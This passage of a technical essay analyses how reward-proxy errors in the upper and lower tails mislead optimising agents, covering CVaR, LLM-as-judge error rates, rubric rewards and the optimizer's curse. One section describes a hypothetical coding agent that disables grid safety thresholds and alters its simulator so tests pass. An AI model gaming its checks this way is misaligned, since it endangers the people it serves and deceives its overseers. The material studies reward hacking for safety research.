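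$$e^{-v^2/2}\,e^{-(t-v)^2/8}\;\propto\;e^{-5v^2/8\,+\,tv/4}.$$

The term tv/4 favours larger values of v more strongly as t grows, so the accepted outcomes concentrate near v = 1. Their average V is 0.74 at t = 1, falls to 0.34 at t = 3, then rises to 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100.

The corrected limit still supports the point of the example. If every outcome had the same normal error, independent of V, the average V would grow without limit, at about t/5. Removing the error from all the best and worst outcomes caps the average at 1. The error is all in the middle when outcomes are ranked by V, but the largest errors are at both ends when they are ranked by U, because middling outcomes get both the highest and the lowest scores.

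A proxy can do much worse if it is noisiest on bad outcomes. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and vary more at some true returns than at others, the highest scores come from the returns where the errors vary most. Suppose half of all outcomes have V = 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have V = −1 and an error with a standard deviation of 2. Outcomes with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average V of 0.52. At a threshold of 3 the average is 0, the same as choosing at random, and at 5 it is −0.95. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a proxy with a rank accuracy of 83% led to a fall in the true return.

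Majka and El-Mhamdi study heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when V is small. In their example, V can't be negative and averages 1. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x, outcomes that score above 100 have an average V of about 0.01. If the chance is 1/x², the average is about 0.0001. The lighter error tail lowers the average V more here, the reverse of what happens when the error is independent of V.

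This dependence is likely under extremal Goodhart, because a search for high scores leads to situations where nobody has checked the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests pass. Among ordinary grids, fewer outages probably mean better management, but this agent earns its excellent score by leaving the grid without protection.

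### The weight of the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make the case for the upper tail without assuming heavy tails or independent errors. They put a language model's possible responses on a scale of true reward from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The proxy gives a response with true reward r a score of u = f(r), where f may put the responses in the wrong order but leaves the overall distribution of scores the same. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). Their Theorem 1 gives the average true reward after training:

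$$E[r]=\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds} .$$

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response with score u, and w(u) is that response's weight, which is e^(u/β) scaled so that the weights total one. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by score gets about 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%. The KL divergence from the starting model depends on β but not on f, so the theorem compares good and bad proxies at the same divergence.

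Zhang and colleagues plot what happens when a proxy reverses the order of the best responses ("top wrong") or of the worst ("worst wrong"). With the top wrong, the trained model performs acceptably at a small KL divergence, but its performance collapses as the divergence grows. A proxy that orders only the best 10% of responses correctly soon performs almost as well as a perfect one. According to the formula, its average true reward is 0.64 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.90 for a perfect proxy, but 0.97 at β = 0.02, compared with 0.98.

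The formula also shows how much a reversal reduces the true reward. At β = 0.1, reversing the worst tenth lowers the average by about 0.000001, while reversing the best tenth lowers it by 0.010, about 8,000 times as much. This is still a small loss, because the reversed responses are all excellent, and however hard the agent optimises, it ends with a true reward of at least 0.9. Reversing the whole top half does much more harm, since the average eventually falls to 0.5, its value before training.

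Neither kind of reversal includes a missed harm, in which an awful response gets an excellent score. Swapping the scores of the worst and best tenths of responses would cut the average true reward at β = 0.1 from 0.90 to 0.33. The awful responses would then rank at the bottom by V but at the top by U, and the weight depends only on U. The theorem is therefore good evidence that errors at high scores matter most in ordinary training, but it isn't evidence about whether proxies make more errors there.

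In the accompanying experiments, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model with rubrics, which are weighted checklists written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics from the prompt alone, then refined some of them by comparing two responses and adding criteria that distinguished the two. The table shows the share of response pairs on which each set of rubrics agreed with a judge, and how often a model trained with those rubrics on medical prompts beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

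| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Agreement, strong responses | Agreement, weaker responses | Win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Every set of rubrics was less accurate on strong responses, perhaps partly because strong responses are closer in quality and so harder for anyone to rank. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

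The rise in the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy at the top, because the final rubrics were better on both strong and weaker responses. A fairer test compares rubrics made from one pair of good responses with rubrics made from one pair of great responses. The rubrics from the great pair were more accurate on strong responses and slightly less accurate on weaker ones, and the model trained on them won more often. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates and might have favoured its own criteria, but scores on HealthBench, which uses experts' rubrics, rose too, from 0.30 to 0.35. In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the best rubrics delayed the decline.

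*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) also points out that reward models can be good at telling good responses from bad ones and still give different scores to equally good responses. An agent that has already learned to avoid bad responses would then spend further training on differences that don't matter.

### Failures at high scores in practice

Upper-tail failures occur in real reward models, but they seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with answers that a computer can check. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, picking the higher-scoring of two programs improved correctness, but picking the highest-scoring of 32 gave correctness 5.9 percentage points lower than picking from two. With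 three others, any selection by score reduced correctness, with drops of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. There were only 32 answers per prompt, so a search over more answers might find more failures.

Developers may not be able to spot a dangerous reward model by its scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the shape of the upper tail separately for each prompt, but in the tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where a limit on N would help. The correctness of the top answers predicted this very well, and so did ordinary ranking accuracy across all answers. A proxy that fails at the top may therefore often be weak elsewhere too.

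Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a proxy that was accurate overall but failed near the top. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Robometer looked accurate overall because most failures were clumsy attempts that achieved little, and it scored these low.

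Training with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore become more common by scoring higher than fumbling, even if it scored lower than success.

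This rule predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would mislead a robot in a stacking task. In that arrangement, training raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. The share didn't rise in the other two. This is good evidence that error is worst at the top, because the proxy was reliable on failures with low scores and unreliable on failures with high scores.

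### No gain, or disaster

In "catastrophic" Goodhart, the true return falls only to its starting level, which is milder than the name suggests. If the error X and the true value V are independent, selecting for high scores can't push the average V below that level, because a higher V always makes the threshold easier to reach. This limit might reassure anyone worried about ruin, but if the starting model is already unsafe, a lack of improvement would be a serious failure. As the examples of the robots and the code generators show, real errors can also depend on V, so the limit may not hold.

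Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a very capable agent ends far below its starting point. They assume that almost all possible outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present state of the world. A robot with random controls can't reach most of them, as it just falls over. A highly capable agent can, and if its proxy contains too little information about the true reward, the outcome with the highest score will probably be one of the worthless ones. To stay above a safety threshold s, the proxy must contain at least

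$$\frac{1}{p}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{q}+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right]\text{ bits}$$

of information about the true reward. Here q is roughly the true reward an agent would get by maximising an arbitrary objective, and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent has, on average across environments, of bringing about any particular outcome. With s = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

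The bound depends on a strong assumption, that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. People can judge many new situations from a few principles, so a proxy may need much less information than the bound implies. Marklund and colleagues consider a case where whole groups of outcomes share the same reward, and argue that the proxy would still need an enormous amount of information. They also prove that a suitably constrained agent can improve on the starting point even with a poor proxy, which fits the pattern of true returns that first rise and then fall.

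All of these results concern agents that maximise an average or pick the highest score. The policy that scores above t with probability c/t gains only because the plain average counts its enormous scores in full, which CVaR does not do. The weight e^(u/β) also comes from maximising an average. Errors at low scores had almost no influence in these settings, so few of the researchers had reason to measure them. In the Llama sample, the reward's longer tail was at the bottom.

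## The case that error is worst at the bottom

A cautious agent with α = 0.05 averages only the lowest 5% of scores, which matter least in ordinary training. A false alarm, where the proxy gives a harmless outcome a very low score, takes up a place in that average, and a missed harm, where it scores a harmful outcome too high, is left out. The case that proxies are worst at the bottom is that both errors are common there and that the tail holds too few outcomes for anyone to notice them.

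### False alarms among the lowest scores

Kwa and colleagues proved that extremely high scores give no information about the true return if the error has a heavy enough upper tail. The same is true of extremely low scores if the lower tail is heavy enough.

The result needs V to have a finite mean and to be independent of X. It also needs −X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: for large x, the sum of two independent copies is about twice as likely to exceed x as one copy is. Finally, the lower tail of X must be sufficiently heavier than that of V. If, for some p > 1,

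$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{p}\,P(V<-t)}{P(X<-t)}=0,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid U\le -t]=E[V].$$

The proof applies the original theorem to −V and −X, which satisfy its hypotheses under the conditions above. Since U = V + X, we have −U = (−V) + (−X), and U ≤ −t exactly when −U ≥ t. The theorem therefore gives E[−V | −U ≥ t] → E[−V], and multiplying both sides by −1 gives E[V | U ≤ −t] → E[V].

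For example, let the true return V be standard normal, and let the chance of an error below −x be 1/x² for large x. About 1% of outcomes then score −10 or less, and their average true return is only about −0.2. Among the lowest 0.01% of scores, it is about −0.02. If the errors were standard normal instead, the average true returns for the lowest 1% and 0.01% of scores would be about −1.9 and −2.8. With the heavy tail, the proxy's CVaR at α = 1% is about −20, but the outcomes it averages over are nearly as good as the average outcome, so most of them are false alarms if an average outcome is acceptable.

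A KL penalty does little to stop an agent from exploiting such errors. Dropping the lowest-scoring 1% of outcomes requires a KL divergence of just 0.01 nats. This raises the proxy's CVaR from about −20 to about −8.5, but the average true return by only 0.002.

This argument assumes that V has a lighter lower tail than X. But people use risk-averse objectives mainly where real losses can be enormous, and there V may have the heavier lower tail. We can then swap V and X in the theorem, and the conclusion reverses. The average error among the lowest-scoring outcomes tends to the overall average error, so these outcomes really are disasters. The assumption that V and X are independent is also doubtful. For example, a proxy that doubles every loss makes huge errors on the worst outcomes, but it never scores a harmless outcome as a loss.

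There is also little evidence that real reward models have heavy lower tails. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores are skewed left, but that skew is compatible with a light tail.

Developers can also rule out a heavy tail by setting a minimum reward. For example, programmers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. But a minimum hides the size of real disasters as well as errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge losses.

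A floor causes a further problem for CVaR. Suppose we clip the scores in the example at −5. More than 1% of outcomes then score exactly −5, so CVaR at α = 1% is also −5. The agent gets no credit for progress until it brings the share of outcomes at the floor below 1%. A floor also doesn't correct the scores of harmful outcomes that the proxy rates as acceptable.

### Missed harms

If the proxy misses a harm and gives the outcome a high score, that outcome has no weight in the proxy's CVaR, which averages only the lowest-scoring fraction α of outcomes. Making the agent more cautious by lowering α doesn't help, because it restricts the average to even lower scores.

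Some automated judges miss most bad outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts and all 14 models then judged the feedback from six of the models. Most of the model judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy.

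Suppose that a developer uses such a judge as a reward. Taking the rates as exactly 96% and 25%, the judge would sort 1,000 pieces of feedback like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid (925)** | 888 | 37 false alarms |
| **Invalid (75)** | 56 missed harms | 19 |

Suppose rejected feedback has a proxy return U of −10, invalid feedback has a true return V of −10, and all other returns are zero. At α = 5%, CVaR is −10 for both U and V, so the proxy looks perfect, but only because two kinds of mistake cancel. The limits on the error in CVaR are the average errors (U − V) on the outcomes that are worst by U and on those that are worst by V. The first average is −6.6, because two-thirds of the rejected feedback is valid, and the second is +7.5, because the judge accepts three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

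Now suppose that cautious training removes all the feedback that the judge rejects and leaves the rest in the same proportions. The only harms left are ones the judge missed, so the proxy's CVaR rises to zero, the best possible value. But the share of invalid feedback falls only from 7.5% to 6.0%, so the true CVaR is still −10.

A stricter judge would miss fewer harms but raise more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share among the 14 judges, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. It would catch 40 of the 75 invalid pieces in the same 1,000 but also reject 150 valid ones, so 79% of its rejections would be false alarms. Combining judges helped a little. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted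 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Checklists can miss harms for a different reason. In the rubrics that Zhang and colleagues used as rewards, each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the share of the total weight that a response earns. One refined rubric for a patient with serious symptoms included a criterion that the response call for urgent imaging. Suppose this criterion has a weight of 3 and the other nine each have a weight of 2. A response that omits the imaging but meets every other criterion scores 18/21, or 0.86, however much the omission might harm the patient. If the proxy leaves out a kind of harm entirely, it misses every instance, and reweighting the scores cannot correct for that.

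### The cost of a false alarm

A natural reply is that false alarms matter little, because an agent that avoids a harmless action loses the action's benefit but hurts nobody.

There is good theoretical support for this in ordinary training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more likely. The logit changes at a rate of

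$$\pi(y)\,\big(U(y)-\bar U\big),$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability, U(y) its proxy reward and Ū the policy's average proxy reward. Training therefore pushes an output down whenever it scores below average. If an output wrongly gets a low score, the agent produces it less often, which usually does no harm unless it was the best output available.

Some false alarms even help training. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre outputs if the starting policy favours them over the best one. Scoring a mediocre output too low steers the agent away from it, so the true reward can rise faster than under a perfectly accurate reward.

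These results assume that the agent maximises an average. When the agent maximises CVaR, false alarms do further damage because they take up places in the tail. With the judge above and α = 5%, each update would use 50 of the 56 rejected pieces of feedback. On average, 33 of those 50 would be valid and need no correction, and 17 would be invalid. The 56 missed harms would have no influence on the update.

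### Gross failures and plausible ones

The claim that judges do worst on bad outputs may seem odd, since a gross failure ought to be easier to recognise than a fine difference between two excellent results. Experiments in which a reward model compares two outputs support that expectation. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) tested models that rate the quality of recorded speech. It sorted pairs of recordings by the difference between their average human ratings. Among the closest pairs, even the best model picked the wrong recording at least 40% of the time, but error rates fell sharply as the gap widened. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their rubrics ranked pairs of weak responses more accurately than pairs of strong ones.

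Comparing two outputs is easier in one respect than judging one alone, because a judge can rank two bad answers correctly and still accept both. The pairwise results are therefore compatible with the low rejection rates that Jain and colleagues measured. Those rejection rates are more relevant to CVaR, which compares scores from different runs and often from different tasks.

A proxy's error also depends on how obvious the failure is. The invalid feedback in the programming study was mostly incorrect suggestions, which can look much like correct ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested factual accuracy with two kinds of wrong answer, those from models instructed to insert subtle errors and those with errors that arose naturally. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A developer who tests a proxy on planted mistakes may therefore overestimate how well it will detect a trained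 agent's mistakes. The robot reward model also had trouble with a less obvious failure. It scored clumsy attempts low but barely distinguished the wrong drawer from the right one.

Some evidence suggests that judges still lean towards acceptance. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared language models with human annotators at recognising answers that violate human rights. Under every prompt, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, but ChatGPT did not. Fanar had the largest imbalance, with about 14 or 20 missed violations per false alarm, depending on the prompt, and about five when the prompt included examples. These ratios compare counts, so they depend partly on how many of the answers were violations. Fanar's safety filter also stopped it from judging many of the violating answers, so its scores have gaps where they matter most.

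When a judge accepts bad outputs more readily than it rejects good ones, it flatters bad policies. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, the rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses as an illustration. If a policy is correct with probability θ, the judge accepts an expected share of

$$0.9\,\theta+0.3\,(1-\theta)$$

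of its answers. A policy that is right 20% of the time gets a score of 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The judge overrates the poor policy by 22 percentage points and underrates the good one by six. Only a policy that is right 75% of the time gets an accurate score.

All these error rates count small and large misjudgements equally, but CVaR is an average, so the size of an error also matters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared a standard reward model, trained only on which of two responses people preferred, with one trained on how strongly they preferred it. The standard model ranked 433 test cases wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points and in some cases by as much as 20. The second model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5 points and never by more than 2.5. Some of this improvement may come from a narrower range of scores, but the result suggests that huge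 errors come partly from the training data and are not inevitable in reward models.

On balance, the measurements suggest that proxies detect gross failures quite well but do poorly on failures that look acceptable, which is a narrower claim than the one this section began with. Whether proxy error is greater among the worst outcomes than among the best therefore depends on how many of the worst look acceptable.

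### How few outcomes the tail contains

Even if the proxy were exact, a risk-averse agent would have a less precise estimate of its objective than a risk-neutral agent would from the same number of runs. An estimate of a fixed policy's CVaR from n runs averages only the αn lowest returns, or 50 out of 1,000 at α = 5%. The other runs only help locate where the tail begins.

Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, give the variance of this estimate for large samples, and Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give the equivalent result for losses. Let q be the VaR of the return Z, and let (q − Z)⁺ be the amount by which Z falls short of q, or zero if it doesn't. Then

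$$\text{variance}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{Var}\big[(q-Z)^+\big]}{\alpha^2 n}\;=\;\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha n}.$$

Here s² is the variance of returns within the tail, and m is the average shortfall there, which is the distance from VaR down to CVaR. The second form follows because only a fraction α of outcomes have any shortfall, which cancels one factor of α.

The second form shows why αn is a good guide to how much data the estimate uses. Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, repeat a much smaller effective sample size, α²n. For 1,000 runs at α = 5%, that would be 2.5 runs instead of 50. This figure matches the α² in the first form but leaves out the factor that cancels.

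A heavier tail increases both s² and m. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, both scaled to an SD of 1. The last two columns give the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) with 1,000 runs.

| Distribution of returns | CVaR at α = 5% | Standard error of the average | Standard error of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −2.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
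| Student's t | −2.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The two CVaRs are similar, but the heavier tail triples the standard error of the CVaR estimate, so it takes about nine times as many runs to estimate CVaR with the same precision. The average is no harder to estimate than before.

The formula doesn't hold for still heavier tails. Zwingmann and Holzmann require the squared returns in the lower tail to have a finite average, and the earlier example, in which the chance of an error below −x is 1/x², doesn't meet this condition. More runs still improve the estimate, but more slowly than usual. The proxy that produces the most false alarms at the bottom is therefore also one whose CVaR is especially hard to estimate.

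Analysts in finance have long known about this problem. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, describe risk forecasts from small samples as extremely uncertain. Kaji and Kang estimated the risk of two bank stocks and an index fund from 293 observations, about a year of data. At α = 5%, only about 15 of these are in the tail. To allow for sampling error, they had to raise their estimates of expected shortfall by up to 70%.

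In a simulator, developers can reduce the sampling error in the proxy's CVaR with importance sampling, which Hong and colleagues describe as very effective for rare events. The simulator produces bad outcomes more often than they naturally occur, and the estimate gives each one less weight to compensate. This method can't correct errors in the scores the proxy gives those outcomes.

The proxy's error is worse at the bottom than at the top because of which outcomes agents learn from and developers can inspect. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the difference, since the best 5% of outcomes are as few as the worst 5%. A risk-neutral agent learns from all of its runs, while a CVaR maximiser relies only on the worst ones. Ordinary training also produces more and more high-scoring outcomes, which developers can examine to correct the proxy. Disasters stay rare or become rarer, so examples of them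 accumulate slowly.

This also makes the proxy's errors on bad outcomes hard to measure. In the programming study, the experts rated 833 pieces of feedback from Claude Opus 3 as valid and only 40 as invalid. If a judge accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for the first rate and about 7 for the second.

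## The case that selection creates error in whichever tail is optimised

A proxy that is equally accurate in both tails can still mislead an agent mainly in the tail the agent optimises. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies and gives each one two scores, the average proxy return of its worst 5% of runs and that of its best 5%. Both scores contain errors, which are equally large in the two tails and average zero across the policies. If the developer picks the policy with the best lower-tail score, that score is probably too high, because an overestimated policy is more likely to be picked. The error in its upper-tail score did not affect the choice, so it is still zero on average. If the developer picks by the upper-tail score instead, that score is the one that is probably too high.

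### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a term that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimate for each option is unbiased, meaning right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

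Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let U be an option's estimated value and V its true value, and let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

$$U_c-V_c\;\ge\;U_c-V_b\;\ge\;U_b-V_b .$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than c. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first can't average less than zero. The proof works for any distribution of errors, and whether the value is an average return, a CVaR or the average of the best outcomes.

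If three options have equal true values and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With ten options, it is 1.54 too high. Equal options are the worst case because the winner then depends only on the errors. The table covers three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. The figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). A mistake in the original simulation had made the reported overestimates much too small.

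| Distance between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Someone who picks the best option 92% of the time should still expect the chosen option to be somewhat worse than estimated. This overestimation is probably mild early in training, when policies differ a lot, and stronger later, when an agent chooses between nearly equal policies.

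Errors that all the options share don't affect which one is chosen. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points too high on average. If the two errors always match, the average overestimate is zero. The commuter's navigation app ignores tolls, for example, but this wouldn't affect its choice if every road charged the same toll.

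### Choosing policies by CVaR

Now let the 100 policies differ in their true CVaR, with a normal distribution and an SD of 1. The proxy's CVaR for each policy contains an independent normal error with an SD of σ. The scores then have an SD of √(1 + σ²), and the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 SDs above the mean. On average, a share σ²/(1 + σ²) of that distance is error and the rest is real, so

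$$\text{overestimate}=\frac{2.51\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},\qquad \text{true value}=\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} .$$

When σ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the overestimate in the winner's score grows from 0.56 to 3.13, and its true CVaR falls from 2.24 to 1.39 above that of the average policy. With a perfect proxy, the winner's true CVaR would be 2.51 above average.

Selection still helps in this model, since the winner is always better than average in expectation. With a million policies instead of 100, the factor of 2.51 rises to about 4.86, which nearly doubles both the overestimate and the true value. (With heavy-tailed errors, the true value could instead fall back towards the average.)

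The same formula applies to the upper tail, or to any other score. Which tail has the larger errors before selection still matters, because those errors determine σ.

CVaR may also have a larger σ than the plain average, even if the proxy is equally accurate everywhere. If each policy's returns are split into twenty equal groups, from the worst 5% to the best 5%, and the proxy's average for each group has an independent error with an SD of 1.5, then CVaR at α = 5% has a σ of 1.5 because it uses only the worst group. The plain average uses all twenty groups, and their errors partly cancel, which reduces σ to 1.5/√20, or about 0.34. If the true averages also have an SD of 1, the proxy overestimates the policy that a risk-neutral developer selects by only 0.27, and that policy's true average is 2.38 above the mean. This advantage depends on the errors being independent. If the proxy overrates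 a policy by the same amount across its whole range, the plain average is just as wrong as CVaR.

The winner's proxy CVaR won't always be too high, because false alarms lower it. In the earlier example with independent noise, the proxy's CVaR was 0.25 too low. If every policy had this bias, the same policy would win, but an overestimate of 0.56 would shrink to 0.31. A developer who compared the winner's proxy CVaR with its true CVaR would then underestimate how much the selection had relied on error.

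Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. In the normal model, this means dividing each score's distance from the mean by 1 + σ². The adjustment makes the scores more realistic, but it can change which policy ranks first only if σ differs between policies. For example, a policy that scores 2 with σ = 0.5 has an expected true value of 1.6, while one that scores 2.5 with σ = 1.5 has an expected true value of 0.77. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is a serious problem for rare harms, because there are few examples from which to estimate σ.

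### Portfolios whose true risk is known

Simulated financial markets provide a good test of this argument because researchers can calculate the true risk of every portfolio. Lim and colleagues simulated five assets modelled on stock indices. In each of 50 simulations, they used 50 months of returns to find the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR for a given expected return, then calculated that portfolio's true CVaR.

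They did this for three kinds of market. In one, returns were normally distributed. In the other two, a shock hit all five assets at once in about one month in twenty, and the size of the loss followed either an exponential distribution or a heavier-tailed power law. The table gives CVaR at α = 1% as a loss in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per month, so lower numbers are better. The investor knew the assets' true average returns and aimed for 40 basis points a month, so the errors come from estimating risk.

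| Market | Estimated CVaR, 50 months of data | True CVaR, 50 months of data | True CVaR, 400 months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 171–588 | 621–942 | 612–709 |
| Exponential shocks | 1,053–4,957 | 2,736–10,610 | 2,728–3,388 |
| Power-law shocks | 469–916 | 1,123–1,778 | 1,112–1,299 |

With 50 months of data, the ranges of estimated and true CVaR didn't overlap in the normal and power-law markets, so all 50 portfolios were riskier than they looked. In the exponential market, the worst portfolio had a true CVaR of 106% of the investment. Investors can lose more than they put in if they sell short, which means selling a borrowed asset in the hope of buying it back for less.

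Lim and colleagues conclude that heavier tails make the problem worse. The absolute errors were much larger with exponential shocks than with normal returns, but the proportional errors were similar across the three markets. In each market, the midpoint of the true range was about twice that of the estimated range.

Small samples alone could produce these gaps. At α = 1%, an estimate from 50 months depends entirely on the worst month, and about 8% of such samples would contain no shock. To separate the effect of selection, Lim and colleagues also estimated the CVaR of randomly chosen portfolios in the normal market. These estimates were slightly too optimistic, because the estimator fits its VaR threshold to the same data it uses to measure the losses. The estimates for the optimised portfolios were generally further off. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that selection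 itself creates error in the lower tail.

The problem remains with a less extreme α. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, simulated ten stocks with 250 days of data and α = 5%, which puts 12.5 days in the tail. Among the chosen portfolios with an average return of 0.1% a day, the true CVaR ranged from a loss of 1.3% to 4%. They then ruled out portfolios whose average return or CVaR was too uncertain. In their simulations, this brought the results closer to the best achievable on average and made them vary less. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, this method relies on knowing which estimates to distrust.

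Investors who want a low CVaR can sometimes do better by minimising variance instead. When returns are normally distributed, the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given expected return also has the lowest CVaR, and variance is easier to estimate because it uses all the data. With normally distributed returns and 50 months of data, Lim and colleagues found that minimising variance gave true CVaRs of 613–691, compared with 621–942 for minimising CVaR directly.

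But CVaR did better with more data in the power-law market. When the investor had no target return and wanted only the least risky portfolio, the true CVaRs were as follows.

| Months of data | Minimising variance | Minimising CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 990–2,151 | 1,043–2,758 |
| 200 | 974–1,764 | 1,007–1,403 |
| 400 | 980–1,580 | 988–1,177 |

With at least 200 months of data (almost 17 years), minimising CVaR avoided the worst results of minimising variance. One likely reason is that rare, enormous losses make variance hard to estimate too. However, investors rarely have that much relevant data.

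### The mirage of arbitrage

Selection can also produce an estimate that improves without limit. Suppose an investor has two months of data. Asset A returned 2% and then −1%, while asset B returned 1% and then −3%, so A did better in both months. The investor can sell B short and put the proceeds into A. For every €100 invested, selling €1,000 of B short would have produced returns of 12% and 19%. Selling €10,000 short would have produced 102% and 199%. The return in the worst month keeps rising as the position grows, so no portfolio has the best estimated CVaR. If B does better than A in the next month, a large position could ruin the investor.

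Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, call this the "mirage of arbitrage" (arbitrage is profit without risk). With more than two assets, the mirage appears whenever one combination of assets beats another in every period of the sample.

Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, worked out how often this happens when α is so small that only the worst observation counts. For N assets with normal returns and T observations, the probability that a best portfolio exists is

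$$p=\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=N-1}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

This equals the chance of getting at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For ten assets, it is 21% with 15 observations, 68% with 20 and 99% with 30. For large portfolios, the probability drops sharply from nearly one to nearly zero as the ratio of assets to observations rises past 1/2, because about half of all tosses are heads.

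Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008) report in *The instability of downside risk measures* that this critical ratio stays very close to 1/2 at the levels investors normally use (α below 10%). An investor with 500 assets therefore needs more than about 1,000 observations for a best portfolio to exist, and far more for that portfolio to be good. Fitting a normal distribution to the data, instead of using the worst observations directly, reduces the instability but doesn't remove it.

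A larger α makes the mirage more likely, even though it uses more of the data. At α = 1, only the averages matter, and one asset almost always has a higher average than another in the sample, so selling the other short raises the estimated average return without limit. At a small α, the position must look profitable even in its worst observations, which happens by chance much less often. In this respect, an agent that optimises its worst results is less likely to be misled by the sample than one that optimises its average.

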